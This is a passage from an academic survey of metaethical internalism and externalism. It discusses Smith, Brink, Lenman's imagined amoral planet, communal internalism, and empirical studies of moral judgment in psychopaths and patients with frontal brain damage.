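Svavarsdóttir's Patrick agrees that he is obliged to help the victim but can't be bothered. He doesn't appear to be ill, weak-willed or confused. As Svavarsdóttir describes him, he seems to meet Dreier's condition if "normal" means free of mental disorder, although a psychiatrist might want to know more about his lack of regret, and whether real people like him reason normally is an empirical question. To find out whether he meets Smith's condition, we have to ask him whether he thinks he would want to help if he were fully informed and had coherent desires.

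Suppose Patrick says that he would. He then accepts that his indifference is a defect by a standard he recognises, and he still doesn't care. Smith can say, without appealing to inverted commas, that this Patrick has really judged that he ought to help and is practically irrational.

But Patrick may say that he has thought about it carefully, and that a better informed and more coherent Patrick would be just as lazy. He says he is still obliged to help, because the victim has done nothing wrong and helping would be easy. His desires match his belief about what he would want, so he isn't irrational in the way the comparison of the two people illustrates. On Smith's analysis, however, he has denied what he would have to believe to judge that helping is right. So it seems Smith must deny that Patrick has made this judgment.

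Smith could avoid this by saying that Patrick did judge that he ought to help, but misunderstood what this amounts to, and was irrational after all. People often have a concept without knowing its correct analysis, and in 1994 Smith said this of philosophers who rejected his analysis, holding that they had a false view of concepts they used. But then we could never tell from Patrick's answers whether he had made the judgment and was irrational, or had not made it.

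Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, no longer insists on the premise of that reply. He still thinks that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected in some way. But he now thinks he was mistaken in 1994 about what makes a person's basic desires open to reasoned criticism, and he looks for a better account in the nature of agency. He also allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined, so that philosophers with other analyses need not be wrong about their own concepts. If so, Patrick may have a concept of obligation that has nothing to do with what a rational person would want. He could then judge that he is obliged to help, and be neither irrational nor confused about his concept.

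### The argument from changes of mind

Smith's main argument for the practicality requirement, which the protester outside the abortion clinic illustrated, concerns what he called good and strong-willed people, whose motivation reliably changes when their moral judgments do. It doesn't start from intuitions about amoralists. In another of his examples, a voter supports the libertarians until a friend convinces him that he should vote for the social democrats, and he is then motivated to vote for them instead.

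How the friend persuades him matters. Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, mentions that the friend might show him that the social democrats would do more for the values he already holds. An externalist can easily explain this case, since the voter has only learned a better way to get what he already wanted. In Galvão's version, the friend convinces him that the social democrats have better values than the libertarians, so his old desires can't explain his new motive. Something in him must have stayed the same while his values changed, and Smith thinks the externalist can only say that it was a desire to do whatever is right.

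The sentence "Kalista desires to do what is right", an example of Dreier's that Zhang uses, has two meanings. It may mean that Kalista wants to do certain things that are in fact right, such as helping the poor and looking after children. Philosophers call this a desire *de re*, about the thing. Or it may mean that she wants to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. This is a desire *de dicto*, about what is said, and she could have it without any idea of what the right thing is. If she then helps the poor, it is because she has concluded that helping them is right.

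Smith charges externalists with fetishism because, he argues, they must trace all of a good person's moral motives to the desire to do what is right. A father would then want his children to flourish only because it is right to promote their flourishing. Someone who cared directly only about doing right would be alienated from the ends that morality aims at.

This seems true of such a person. The externalist's best answer is that good people needn't be like him. Copp's example is Dena, who cares directly about the well-being, fair treatment and mental health of her friends and family, and then also acquires a desire to do whatever is right. Copp sees no reason to think worse of her for this extra desire, and it would be enough to explain why her motivation changes when she changes her mind about what is right.

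Copp also doubted that a desire of this kind is needed. A good person might be disposed to want to do a thing once she believes it is right. She would not need a general desire to do right, just as a person who gets hungry at noon does not need a general desire to want food at noon. In the abstract of *Belief, reason, and motivation* (1997), Copp concludes that Smith's defence of the practicality requirement fails.

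Svavarsdóttir is more willing to accept something like the desire Smith criticised. She thinks a good person does want to be moral, but that this includes wanting to be honest, fair, kind and considerate. Such a person usually responds directly to someone who needs comfort, without the thought that comforting him is the right thing to do. The desire to be moral works in the background, leading her from judging that she should do something to wanting to do it. Since she needn't think about the desire when she acts, it doesn't distance her from the people she helps.

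Zhang tries to defend the charge of fetishism by switching to R. Jay Wallace's definition, on which fetishism is giving interest and attention to objects that don't deserve it. Zhang's example is Bob, who collects expensive shoes, treats them almost as companions and takes an erotic interest in them. Bob may also love his family, but this doesn't make him less of a shoe fetishist. Likewise, Dena's direct concern for her friends wouldn't clear her of fetishism if rightness isn't worth caring about for its own sake. Zhang thinks it isn't, and concludes that even someone moved only partly by the desire to do right is a moral fetishist.

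Zhang's point about Bob shows that Copp can't win merely by giving Dena other desires. But the argument now depends on whether caring about rightness is like loving a shoe, and the two seem very different. People are often unsure what they should do. A woman who learns that an old friend has stolen from a charity may be torn between loyalty to the friend and concern for the people the charity helps. We would think well of her for wanting to find out what is right and to do it even if it turned out to be the harder thing. We would also rather that a racist had some wish to do right, whatever that turned out to be, since his direct concerns need correcting.

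The charge also fails against Copp's other suggestion, because a disposition to acquire direct desires isn't an interest in rightness. That suggestion is close to Smith's own view. According to Zhang, Smith holds that rationality disposes a person towards coherence between her judgments and her motivation, so when the voter is persuaded, he acquires a direct desire to vote for the social democrats. On both accounts, a standing disposition survives the voter's change of values and produces a new, underived motive. Smith attributes this disposition to the voter's rationality, and Copp can attribute it to his good character. So if the voter isn't a fetishist on Smith's account, he isn't one on Copp's either.

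Some critics misunderstood the phrase "good and strong-willed", and Zhang notes that Smith later clarified it. He meant people who reliably bring their motivation into line with their moral judgments, and who don't suffer from weakness of will and similar conditions. This raises a further problem for the argument, because it needs no explaining that motivation follows judgment in people defined this way. It is still a good question why so many people are like this. Copp, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubted that moral motivation is even as regular as philosophers assume. To the extent that it is regular, upbringing, sympathy, and the wish to justify oneself to others may explain much of it.

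So the argument from changes of mind doesn't establish the practicality requirement. It does refute a crude externalism on which a good person's only basic moral motive is to do what is right, but few externalists hold this view. The argument is better evidence about what good people are like than about whether bad or indifferent people can make moral judgments. Bosco (2025) re-examines it and questions whether it is as decisive against externalism as Smith thought.

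### Which versions still need inverted commas

Unconditional internalists have to explain away Agnes as well as Patrick. The inverted-commas reply is of little use with Agnes, because her verdict doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks. This is a strong reason to give up the unconditional thesis, even for people who don't find Patrick believable.

An internalist who accepts Smith's condition can say that Agnes makes a real judgment but is irrational, and can say the same of any amoralist who admits that he would want to do right if he were thinking straight. The internalist needs another reply only for the clear-headed amoralist who denies this. He can give Hare's reply if that person's verdicts follow other people's, and otherwise Smith's, that the person tries to make moral judgments and fails. On Dreier's condition, if normal people are those without a mental disorder, the inverted-commas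 reply has to cover every healthy person who is unmoved by a moral judgment, including the retired aid worker. If indifference to one's moral judgments is itself abnormal, no amoralist needs the reply, but the internalist then disagrees with Brink only about the word "normal".

Millar drops the condition that the judge be rational or normal, and holds instead that a person who makes a moral judgment holds herself and others to account. She can do this sincerely without being motivated on a given occasion, provided that she is generally susceptible to feelings such as guilt and resentment. Agnes can therefore make moral judgments even in her depression if she still has the capacity for such feelings. Someone who never has them can't make moral judgments in Millar's sense, though Millar concedes that it is logically possible to have moral beliefs without motivation. Anyone who counts such beliefs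 as moral judgments will take this as a concession to externalism.

Björklund and colleagues describe a looser internalism, which they call deferred. On this view, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, either she is at least somewhat motivated to do it or her judgment is relevantly connected to other moral judgments that motivation does accompany. Some philosophers look for the connected judgments in the person's community. They can also be her own earlier ones, in which case the aid worker's twenty years of work are enough to make her present judgment genuine. Patrick says that he once tried to live by moral standards, so he too can judge that he is obliged to help. The inverted-commas reply is then needed only for an amoralist whom no moral judgment has ever moved. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it is hard to say how much still separates internalism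 from externalism once the connection is this loose.

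## Could a whole society be amoralist?

Brink asked his readers to imagine one amoralist. Lenman thinks she seems possible only because we imagine her among people who care about morality, so he asks us to imagine a world where nobody does. On a planet he calls Amorality, there are moral facts, and the inhabitants are much better than we are at discovering them. Their universities have morality departments, where moral scientists detect and record these facts. People find this work interesting, as some people on Earth find pure mathematics interesting, but no discovery ever affects what anyone wants or does. Lenman allows that the inhabitants might all be upstanding citizens, provided that they act well for some non-moral reason or for none.

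Lenman calls the story preposterous, and says it shouldn't be if externalism is true. If one person can make moral judgments without being motivated by them, why couldn't everyone? The story does become puzzling once we add details. Suppose a moral scientist proves that it is wrong to let strangers drown. Her colleagues congratulate her, and they all walk home past a drowning man without slowing down or feeling any discomfort. It isn't clear what they think she has proved.

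Lenman considers an objection. Suppose the department's records reached Earth and we found them enormously important, perhaps because they settled questions we had argued about for centuries. It would then be natural to say that the scientists had been studying right and wrong. He replies by comparing the scientists to his aliens who don't eat. We would identify the property the aliens study with deliciousness only because we enjoy the foods that have it. Likewise, he thinks, we would identify the moral scientists' property with goodness only because of how we respond to it.

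This reply depends on "wrong" being like "delicious". Beings immune to every poison might still find out which plants poison people. Their list would be a list of poisonous plants, and they would understand it as one, because being poisonous is a matter of what a plant does to people who eat it. An externalist who thinks wrongness is a matter of what an act does to its victims will say the moral scientists are like these beings. So the deliciousness case illustrates Lenman's view of Amorality more than it supports it.

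### The regress

Internalists can use the inverted-commas reply to explain why the story seems absurd. If unmoved people can only report what others count as wrong, then people on Amorality have nobody's opinion to report, because everyone there is unmoved.

Lenman presents the problem as a regress in the meaning of "good", and the same regress arises for "wrong". Suppose everyone in a society uses these words only in inverted commas.

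1. "X is wrong" means "The others count X as wrong".
2. To count X as wrong is to judge that X is wrong.
3. So, by 1, to count X as wrong is to judge that the others count X as wrong.
4. Putting 3 into 1, "X is wrong" means "The others judge that the people around them count X as wrong".
5. Step 4 still contains the phrase "count X as wrong", so we have to apply step 3 again, and so on without end.

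A small example shows why this never yields a verdict. Suppose the village has shrunk to Ines, Tom and Agnes, who all know one another's minds, and each of them now means by "Sunday washing is wrong" that both of the others count it as wrong. Then each counts the washing as wrong if and only if the other two do. Six of the eight possible combinations break this rule. If only Ines counts it as wrong, she is mistaken about the other two. If Ines and Tom do and Agnes doesn't, they are mistaken about Agnes, and by the rule she should have joined them. The other two combinations, in which all three count it as wrong or none of them does, both fit the rule.

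Both combinations are consistent, and nothing favors either. Facts about the washing can't decide between them because the villagers aren't talking about the washing, and facts about their opinions can't because each opinion is only about the other two. The same two combinations would be consistent for murder and for whistling. If Ines asks Tom, he will say that it depends on her and Agnes. Even if all three happened to say "wrong", they would be attributing to one another a thought that nobody could state.

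Some circles of this kind are harmless. People accept banknotes largely because they expect others to accept them, and nobody has to think the paper is valuable in itself. But accepting a banknote means handing over goods for it, and we can describe that without mentioning anyone's expectations. If counting an act as wrong meant something like refusing to do it, or punishing those who did, the villagers' beliefs about one another would also have a definite subject. But an internalist will point out that people who refuse and punish are motivated.

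Lenman compares the situation to a Keynesian beauty contest, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes. Entrants rank photographs of women in order of beauty, and the judges determine the correct ranking by counting the entrants' votes. Each entrant therefore has to guess what the others will guess that the others will guess. Lenman found a real contest of this kind on the back of a beer mat. People can play because they use the word "beauty" directly in the rest of their lives, so they rank the photographs by conventional standards. If people used the word only in the contest, entrants would have no idea how to begin.

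So inverted-commas use depends on plain use somewhere, though the dependence can be indirect. Ines might report the opinion of villagers who are repeating what a minister told them, and the minister might have been passing on the views of bishops who died long ago. But at some point somebody must have judged the matter for herself.

The regress rules out a society where everyone always uses moral words in inverted commas. It doesn't by itself rule out Amorality, because an externalist will say that the moral scientists use "wrong" in the plain way, to make judgments of their own that don't move them. To show that the planet is impossible, we also need the premise that people who are completely unmoved can only be reporting moral opinions, which externalists reject. Lenman's argument is better understood as a challenge to explain why the story is absurd. Internalists can say that it contains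 reports without any opinions to report, and he thinks that externalists have no comparable explanation.

### Does human nature explain it?

Externalists might appeal to human nature, as Brink did when he traced moral motivation to widely shared sympathy. Lenman imagines a stronger, roughly Aristotelian version, on which a creature's good is its own flourishing, and a creature could hardly know what its flourishing required without caring about it. On this account, the people of Amorality are either unimaginably unlike us or investigating something very different from the actual moral facts, so it isn't surprising that we have trouble imagining them.

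Lenman answers with a dilemma. If human nature makes moral indifference so hard to conceive, it should make the lone amoralist hard to conceive too, and then Brink loses his counterexample to internalism. If it doesn't, the absurdity of a planet of amoralists remains unexplained. The externalist needs something that rules out the amoral society but leaves room for the individual amoralist.

An externalist might try to make room for the amoralist by treating her as confused. Suppose goodness is the relief of suffering, and that anyone who believes an act will relieve suffering must want it done. Someone who hasn't realised that goodness is the relief of suffering could still be unmoved by what she calls good. She might think that only keeping the Sabbath is good, and have no interest in keeping it. But she will want to relieve suffering as much as a saint does. Lenman remarks that her amoralism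 now looks like a slip in the use of a word, and she is certainly nothing like the sociopath Brink had in mind.

Lenman is right about this version, but Brink's explanation makes a weaker claim, and the dilemma doesn't obviously apply to it. If sympathy is common but not universal, that fact both allows for occasional amoralists and makes a whole society of them very unlikely. Suppose one person in a hundred lacks all moral motivation, independently of everyone else. We should then expect to meet such people from time to time, but the chance that all fifty inhabitants of a village are like this is one in 10^100. An amoralist society would also have trouble enforcing agreements or raising children, and its members would have little reason to invent moral words.

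Lenman could reply that unlikely things are often easy to imagine. We can easily imagine a village where all fifty people happen to have red hair, whereas Amorality seems to make no sense. The inhabitants of Amorality also aren't human, so facts about human sympathy don't tell us what they could be like. This reply seems good, so Brink's explanation won't help an externalist who agrees that the planet is inconceivable. She can say instead that the planet is possible but very strange, and that we mistake the strangeness for impossibility. According to Björklund and colleagues, Svavarsdóttir and others insist that we can imagine amoralists without assuming that anyone around them is morally motivated. Their opponents suspect them of tacitly assuming it.

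Lenman's dilemma also assumes that whatever makes the amoral society impossible must make the lone amoralist impossible. A number of philosophers deny this.

### Communal internalism

Communal internalism is the view that a judgment counts as moral only if judgments of its kind generally motivate people in the judge's community, even if they don't motivate the judge. It allows for Patrick, who lives among people like Virginia, but rules out Amorality. James Dreier proposed a mixed version in 1990. As Björklund and colleagues report it, an unmoved person can still make a moral judgment if she was morally motivated in the past, or if her judgment is connected to a practice in which moral judgments often motivate people.

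Dreier supported his view with an imaginary community of Sadists, which Tresan describes in *Metaethical Internalism* (2009). The Sadists have a word that they apply to the same things we call "right", such as helping and honesty, but these things repel them. Dreier thought it clear that a Sadist who applies the word to helping doesn't believe that helping is right. Simon Blackburn reached a similar conclusion about indifference, which he thought we can make sense of only against a background where talk of duty expresses concern. In his summary, "externalists can have individual cases, but internalism wins the war". Even Philippa Foot, who rejected internalism about individuals, thought that part of what makes a term moral is that people generally use it to teach particular kinds of conduct, though she added that nothing follows about what any particular speaker must feel.

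Jon Tresan developed the communal view in papers of 2006 and 2009. He compares moral beliefs to money. There could be no money if nobody had ever exchanged goods and services for it, because being exchanged is part of what we mean by "money". But a shopkeeper can frame the first banknote she earns and never spend it, and the note is still money. In the same way, moral beliefs might exist only where there is a social practice of letting them guide action, even though some people who have them take no part in it. He concludes that there can be amoralists, "though not without some moralists".

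This claim differs from the internalism of the earlier sections. It says that a community must have some moral motivation before anyone in it can make a moral judgment, whereas the earlier internalism says that every moral judgment brings motivation to the person who makes it. The first can be true when the second is false, just as there could be no money without trade although some banknotes are never traded. So even if Amorality is impossible, it doesn't follow that Patrick is. Lenman wanted to defend internalism about individuals, but his planet supports only the communal claim unless he can show that nothing else explains the difference between the planet and Patrick. Tresan's account of what we mean by "moral belief" does explain it.

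As with Tresan's planets, the necessity may come only from how we classify beliefs, so the communal claim does not imply that moral beliefs have any special power to motivate. Tresan (2009), in *The Challenge of Communal Internalism*, argues for the communal view at greater length and thinks the case for it is far stronger than the case for internalism about individuals.

Communal internalism gives expressivists little support. If Patrick judges that he is obliged to help but has no relevant desire, it is hard to see how his judgment could consist in such a desire. Björklund and colleagues make this point about Blackburn, an expressivist who seems to accept a communal view. Communal internalism also makes the inverted-commas reply unnecessary for lone amoralists. Owen can hold eccentric moral opinions, provided that he lives among people whose moral opinions move them.

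Tresan's account has the odd consequence, however, that a scientist on Amorality could have a belief with exactly the same content as Marta's belief that eating meat is wrong, and yet not believe that eating meat is wrong. Tresan accepts that a moral belief might not have been moral, and compares it to a car, which would not have been a car if the same metal parts had come together by chance in a world without minds. But if the scientist believes the same thing as Marta, for the same reasons, then denying that the scientist has made a moral judgment seems to be only a decision about a label. Brink could accept that decision and say that he always meant his amoralists to be people with such beliefs.

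The reference to a community also raises a difficulty. Suppose Owen, who has never been moved by a moral judgment, settles on a remote island with a few people like him. On a strict reading of the communal view, he may stop making moral judgments once he is there, even though he has not changed his mind about anything. Dreier avoids this by requiring only a connection to a motivating practice, which Owen has because he learned his moral words at home. But that connection may then have to hold across long distances, and perhaps long periods.

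### A society of hypocrites

Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Internalists Beware*, argue against the communal view by imagining that we are all amoralists already. On their cynical hypothesis, human beings evolved the ability to tell right from wrong because it helped them cooperate. They also came to dislike and punish other people's wrongdoing. But they never acquired any moral motive to behave well, only a desire to look moral to others and to themselves. When someone keeps a burdensome promise, this desire moves her, although she sincerely thinks otherwise.

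They illustrate the mechanism with experiments in which Daniel Batson and colleagues asked people to divide a rewarding task and a boring one between themselves and another participant. The subjects chose in private and could flip a coin. Of those who didn't use the coin, 90% gave themselves the better task, and so did 90% of those who said they had flipped it. A fair coin would have given them the better task about half the time. When Batson's group sat people in front of a mirror, only 50% of those who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task.

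Björnsson and Francén Olinder think the cynical hypothesis is probably false, and the experiments certainly don't establish it. But they say that if it turned out to be true, we would conclude that moral opinions motivate people less directly than we had supposed, not that nobody had ever thought anything wrong. Scientists gave up the concept of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, because without the release there was nothing left for the concept to explain. But we would still want to know what people think is wrong, since their opinions would still affect whom they blame and how they justify themselves.

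Björnsson and Francén Olinder also explain why Lenman's planet still seems absurd. Saul Kripke pointed out that if explorers found reptiles in a distant jungle that looked just like tigers, we would say that they weren't tigers. But if all the animals we have ever called tigers turned out to be reptiles, we would say that tigers are reptiles. Björnsson and Francén Olinder think that we judge the opinions of an imaginary planet as we judge the reptiles in the jungle, by comparing them with familiar examples. Since we assume that our own moral opinions motivate us, opinions that don't motivate anyone seem too different to count as moral. They say that anyone who concludes from this that unmotivated moral opinions are conceptually impossible commits the "deviance fallacy".

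This diagnosis is plausible, and it gives externalists the explanation that Lenman said they lacked. The cynical hypothesis is less damaging to the communal view. The people it describes aren't indifferent like the moral scientists, since they resent and punish one another's wrongdoing. Lenman counts even urging others not to swear as showing some motivation, so by his standard they aren't amoralists. The hypothesis counts only against versions of internalism that require a distinctively moral motive for one's own good behaviour. As Björnsson and Francén Olinder say, it is compatible with a weaker requirement that moral opinions belong to a system that often affects what people do.

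Ridge (2019), in *Internalists Relax*, defends the stricter requirement with an argument about blame. Following Stephen Darwall, he argues that it makes no sense to blame someone for an act while admitting that she had no decisive reason to avoid it. So a person who judges that she would be blameworthy for breaking a promise is committed to thinking that she has decisive reason to keep it. Ridge says that if she thinks about whether to keep it and the moral reasons don't move her, she is less than fully rational, unless she believes she also has a decisive reason of another kind.

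Svavarsdóttir doubted this link between blame and reasons when Skorupski proposed a similar one. Even if we accept it, Ridge has defended only a conditional internalism. He admits that his principle is consistent with the cynical scenario if everyone in it is irrational. Calling the hypocrites irrational would be a serious criticism, but they would still be making moral judgments, so the principle doesn't quite justify the claim in his subtitle that we can't all be amoralists.

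### A society that stops caring

The society Amorality has never had any moral concern. A society that loses its moral concern is a harder test for communal internalism. Suppose a chemical in the world's water removes everyone's moral motivation overnight. On Sunday Agnes thinks that cheating is wrong and would hate to do it. On Monday she still thinks so, for the same reasons, but neither she nor anyone else cares anymore.

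If a judgment counts as moral only when judgments of that kind motivate people in the community at the time, then nobody makes moral judgments on Monday. This is as hard to believe as the claim that Agnes gave up her opinions when she became depressed, since nobody has changed their mind in either case. It is no easier to believe if people stop caring gradually, because Patrick's opinions would then stop being moral when the number who still care fell below some level, even if he had never met any of them.

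The comparison with money supports this result less than it might seem to. When a government withdraws a banknote and nobody will accept it any longer, it stops being money, although the paper hasn't changed. But we are interested in money mainly for what people will exchange for it. We are interested in moral judgments partly for what people do about them, but also for what people think is true and how they argue for it, and the chemical doesn't change these last two.

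Dreier's version fares better because it counts past motivation. The adults were moved by their moral judgments until Sunday, so on Monday they still make moral judgments. But their children have never been moved by such judgments and live among people who aren't moved by them either, so this reasoning doesn't cover them. Some of the children may speak in inverted commas, reporting their parents' opinions. This doesn't start a regress, because the parents judge for themselves.

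Other children may do more than report. A girl two generations later might decide that her grandparents were wrong to think that beating dogs is harmless fun. She might argue from what it is like for the dogs, the kind of reason her grandparents accepted in other cases, and stand by her view when everyone disagrees. Like Owen, she isn't reporting what any group thinks. A communal internalist who says that she makes no moral judgment has to explain what else she is doing. It is simpler to say that she makes one, using a concept inherited from people who cared.

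In that case a society could go on making moral judgments for a thousand years after its last moral motive had disappeared. Amorality might be such a society. If we learned that the moral scientists' ancestors founded the departments because they wanted to live well, and that later generations kept the interest in morality but lost that wish, we would have a fair idea of what the scientists were doing. The story would still be very strange, but it would no longer seem preposterous. The communal requirement would then be only that someone, at some time, was morally motivated. Brink could accept this without changing his view, since he can agree that people who had never cared about one another would probably not have invented moral words.

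## Evidence from psychopaths, patients and surveys

Brink thought that some sociopaths were real amoralists. If he was right about even one of them, there would be no need to argue about whether Patrick is conceivable. But that person would have to make genuine moral judgments and have no motivation to act on them. Psychologists have tested the moral judgments of psychopaths and of people with certain brain injuries in some detail, but they have done much less to find out whether these people lack any motivation to act on them.

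### Moral and conventional wrongs

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness, and a lack of empathy and guilt. Researchers usually identify it using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which a clinician scores from a long interview and medical and court records. The psychologist Robert Hare, who devised it, is not the R. M. Hare who wrote about inverted commas. The checklist covers lack of remorse, but also early behavioural problems and an unstable way of life, so a high score doesn't by itself show that someone is indifferent to morality.

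The best-known experiments borrow a task from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces his influence on philosophers. In the task, an experimenter describes one child who pulls another's hair and one who talks in class, and asks whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three say that talking would then be acceptable but that hitting or pulling hair would not. They treat the wrongness of talking, but not of hitting, as depending on an authority.

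In 1995 James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. He expected the psychopaths, who lack empathy, to treat moral wrongs as mere breaches of convention. Instead, they tended to treat breaches of convention like moral wrongs, saying that none of the acts would be acceptable no matter who allowed them. They were also less likely than the other patients to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was bad. Blair suspected that they were trying to show that they had learned the rules, since they hoped to be released.

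Internalists can welcome this result. If a psychopath sees no difference in kind between hitting a waiter and wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, perhaps he has no concept of moral wrongness, and so isn't an amoralist in Brink's sense. But the result doesn't support the inverted-commas diagnosis in particular. Suppose Ines took the test and simply reported common opinion. She would say that if the teacher allowed both, hair-pulling would still be wrong but talking would be fine, because most people think so, and she would pass. Somebody who speaks in inverted commas would fail only if he were badly informed about other people's opinions. Smith's suggestion that amoralists try and fail to make moral judgments fits Blair's finding better, provided the psychopaths were answering honestly.

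Psychopathic offenders in earlier tests could call every act wrong without penalty, so their answers may have been strategic. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl 2012) used a forced-choice test to discourage such answers. Participants had to sort acts into moral and conventional violations, and their answers were compared with the researchers' own classification. They were 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group of people outside prison. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some components of the score did, as did characteristics unrelated to psychopathy, such as IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

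This study is much larger than Blair's, and it undermines the claim that psychopaths can't draw the distinction. But it doesn't show that they make moral judgments of their own. The researchers had fixed the correct answers in advance, and a participant could reach them by knowing how most people classify such acts. Ines would do very well on this version too. So we can't tell from a participant's score whether they are using moral terms in the inverted-commas sense.

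### Verdicts on dilemmas

Other researchers have asked people to judge cases where there is no rule to repeat. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one person. In another, the five can be saved only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, put 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. All three groups endorsed impersonal harms, such as flipping a switch, more often than harms involving physical contact, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care about it, which would make them very like Brink's amoralist.

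The data don't establish this. A sample of only fourteen people could easily miss a real difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas where physically harming one person would benefit others, the psychopaths endorsed the harm 20 to 40% more often than the other groups. Also, the question was "Would you X?", which asks what a person would do, not whether it would be right. Marta might well say that she would eat the burger but shouldn't.

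Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, studied choice and judgment separately in 102 French students. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would carry out the harmful act, but no more likely to call it acceptable. An externalist would expect this pattern if motivation can weaken by degrees while moral judgment stays the same. But the students, almost nine in ten of them women, were answering a questionnaire, and the result doesn't suggest that any of them was completely unmoved by their moral judgments.

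Cima and colleagues have only indirect evidence for the other half of their claim, that psychopaths don't care. The psychopaths had committed serious crimes and had high checklist scores, and a stressful test didn't raise their cortisol, a stress hormone, the way it did in the other men. But a man can stay calm under stress and still have some wish not to cheat a friend. His crimes don't show that he had no motive against them, just as the bully's taunts don't show that the bully felt no reluctance. To find an amoralist, the researchers would have had to measure whether a particular verdict had any influence on the man who gave it.

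Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The studies covered dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning, but not the moral/conventional task. Overall, psychopathy correlated at 0.14 with atypical moral judgment, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.41, where the more psychopathic people did better, to 0.67. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, so even the small overall figure may be too high. Larsen cites this analysis in arguing that there is little evidence for the common belief that psychopaths lack moral judgment.

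"Atypical" answers in these studies are hard to interpret because of how they are scored. In the dilemmas, willingness to sacrifice one person to save several counted towards the supposed deficit, so a conscientious utilitarian would also look deficient. The reasoning tests derive from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which people progress from self-interest and fear of punishment, through deference to authority, to universal principles. In five samples, more psychopathic people gave less weight to principled reasons, with a correlation of −0.22. This finding is more relevant, but the tests ask people to rank reasons that the experimenter supplies. People can recognise good moral reasons, and so rank them well, without accepting them, just as an atheist can recognise good theological reasons.

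Some differences are more specific. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more lenient than other offenders towards people who cause harm by accident. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathy affected judgments about frightening people but had little effect on judgments about physically hurting them. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, the four components of the checklist score had contrasting associations with people's decisions in dilemmas. If some components push answers in opposite directions, the total score would hide this, which may be why earlier studies disagreed.

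None of these studies tests whether a psychopath's verdict is his own or a report of what others think. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the closest test. Researchers gave American online workers moral dilemmas and asked some of them whether they personally found the action acceptable, and others whether society would. If more psychopathic people differ from the rest only because they misunderstand what society accepts, psychopathy should be related in the same way to both sets of answers. If they know what society accepts but have different standards of their own, it should be related mainly to the personal answers. The results suggested that both misunderstanding and different standards contribute.

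This counts against a simple inverted-commas diagnosis, because someone who only reported society's standard would have no separate personal standard. But it doesn't support Brink either, because a man who says that society condemns an act but that he finds it acceptable has not judged it wrong, so his indifference is unsurprising. Brink needs someone who says that the act is unacceptable by his own standards and still doesn't care. The participants also weren't diagnosed psychopaths. And a person may call an act "acceptable to me" when he means only that he wouldn't mind doing it.

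A psychopath who made genuine moral judgments that did not motivate him would refute unconditional internalism, but a conditional internalist could ask whether he is rational or normal. According to PhilPapers' summary of this literature, Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett have argued that psychopaths reason badly as well as feel little. If psychopaths often fail to pursue even their own long-term interests, Smith could say that their indifference to their moral judgments is part of a wider irrationality. Dreier could cite the diagnosis as evidence that they are not normal. So an actual psychopath is a less awkward case for conditional internalists than Patrick, who seems to have no such problems.

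### Patients with frontal damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is a region at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes. Damage to it in adulthood can throw a person's life into disorder while leaving their intelligence and knowledge largely intact. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who had an iron rod driven through his skull in 1848. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied similar patients and called their condition "acquired sociopathy".

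Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, presents these patients as "walking counterexamples" to internalism. She argues that internalists must either qualify their thesis until it is no longer interesting or state it as a substantive claim, which the patients show to be false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) reports that patients typically score well on Kohlberg's tests, so they seem competent with moral words and concepts. But it also reports that emotionally charged material produces only a weak skin-conductance response in them (they sweat less than other people do). Together with what patients say about themselves, this suggests that their moral judgments don't move them.

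These patients are in one way better candidates than psychopaths. A psychopath may never have cared about morality, whereas somebody injured at forty learned moral words in the normal way and acted on his moral judgments for decades. He is like a person who loses her sight as an adult and keeps her colour concepts. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and others described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old and who reasoned poorly about moral problems. Two cases prove little, but they fit the idea that a person needs certain emotional responses to acquire moral concepts but not to keep using them. If true, that idea would be enough for Roskies's argument.

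Michael Cholbi replied in 2006 that the patients don't have the moral beliefs they profess. He thinks that internalism best explains why moral belief and motivation usually occur together, and that what the patients say about their own beliefs is not enough to overturn it. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that Cholbi's own commitments prevent him from explaining the patients' behaviour without crediting them with moral beliefs. She also finds his argument circular, because if the main reason to doubt a patient's belief is that he lacks motivation, only someone who already accepts internalism will share the doubt. Expressivists had the same problem with Patrick. Cholbi could avoid the circularity by finding another fault in the patients' judgments, such as an inability to apply them to new cases, but their scores on Kohlberg's tests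 count against this.

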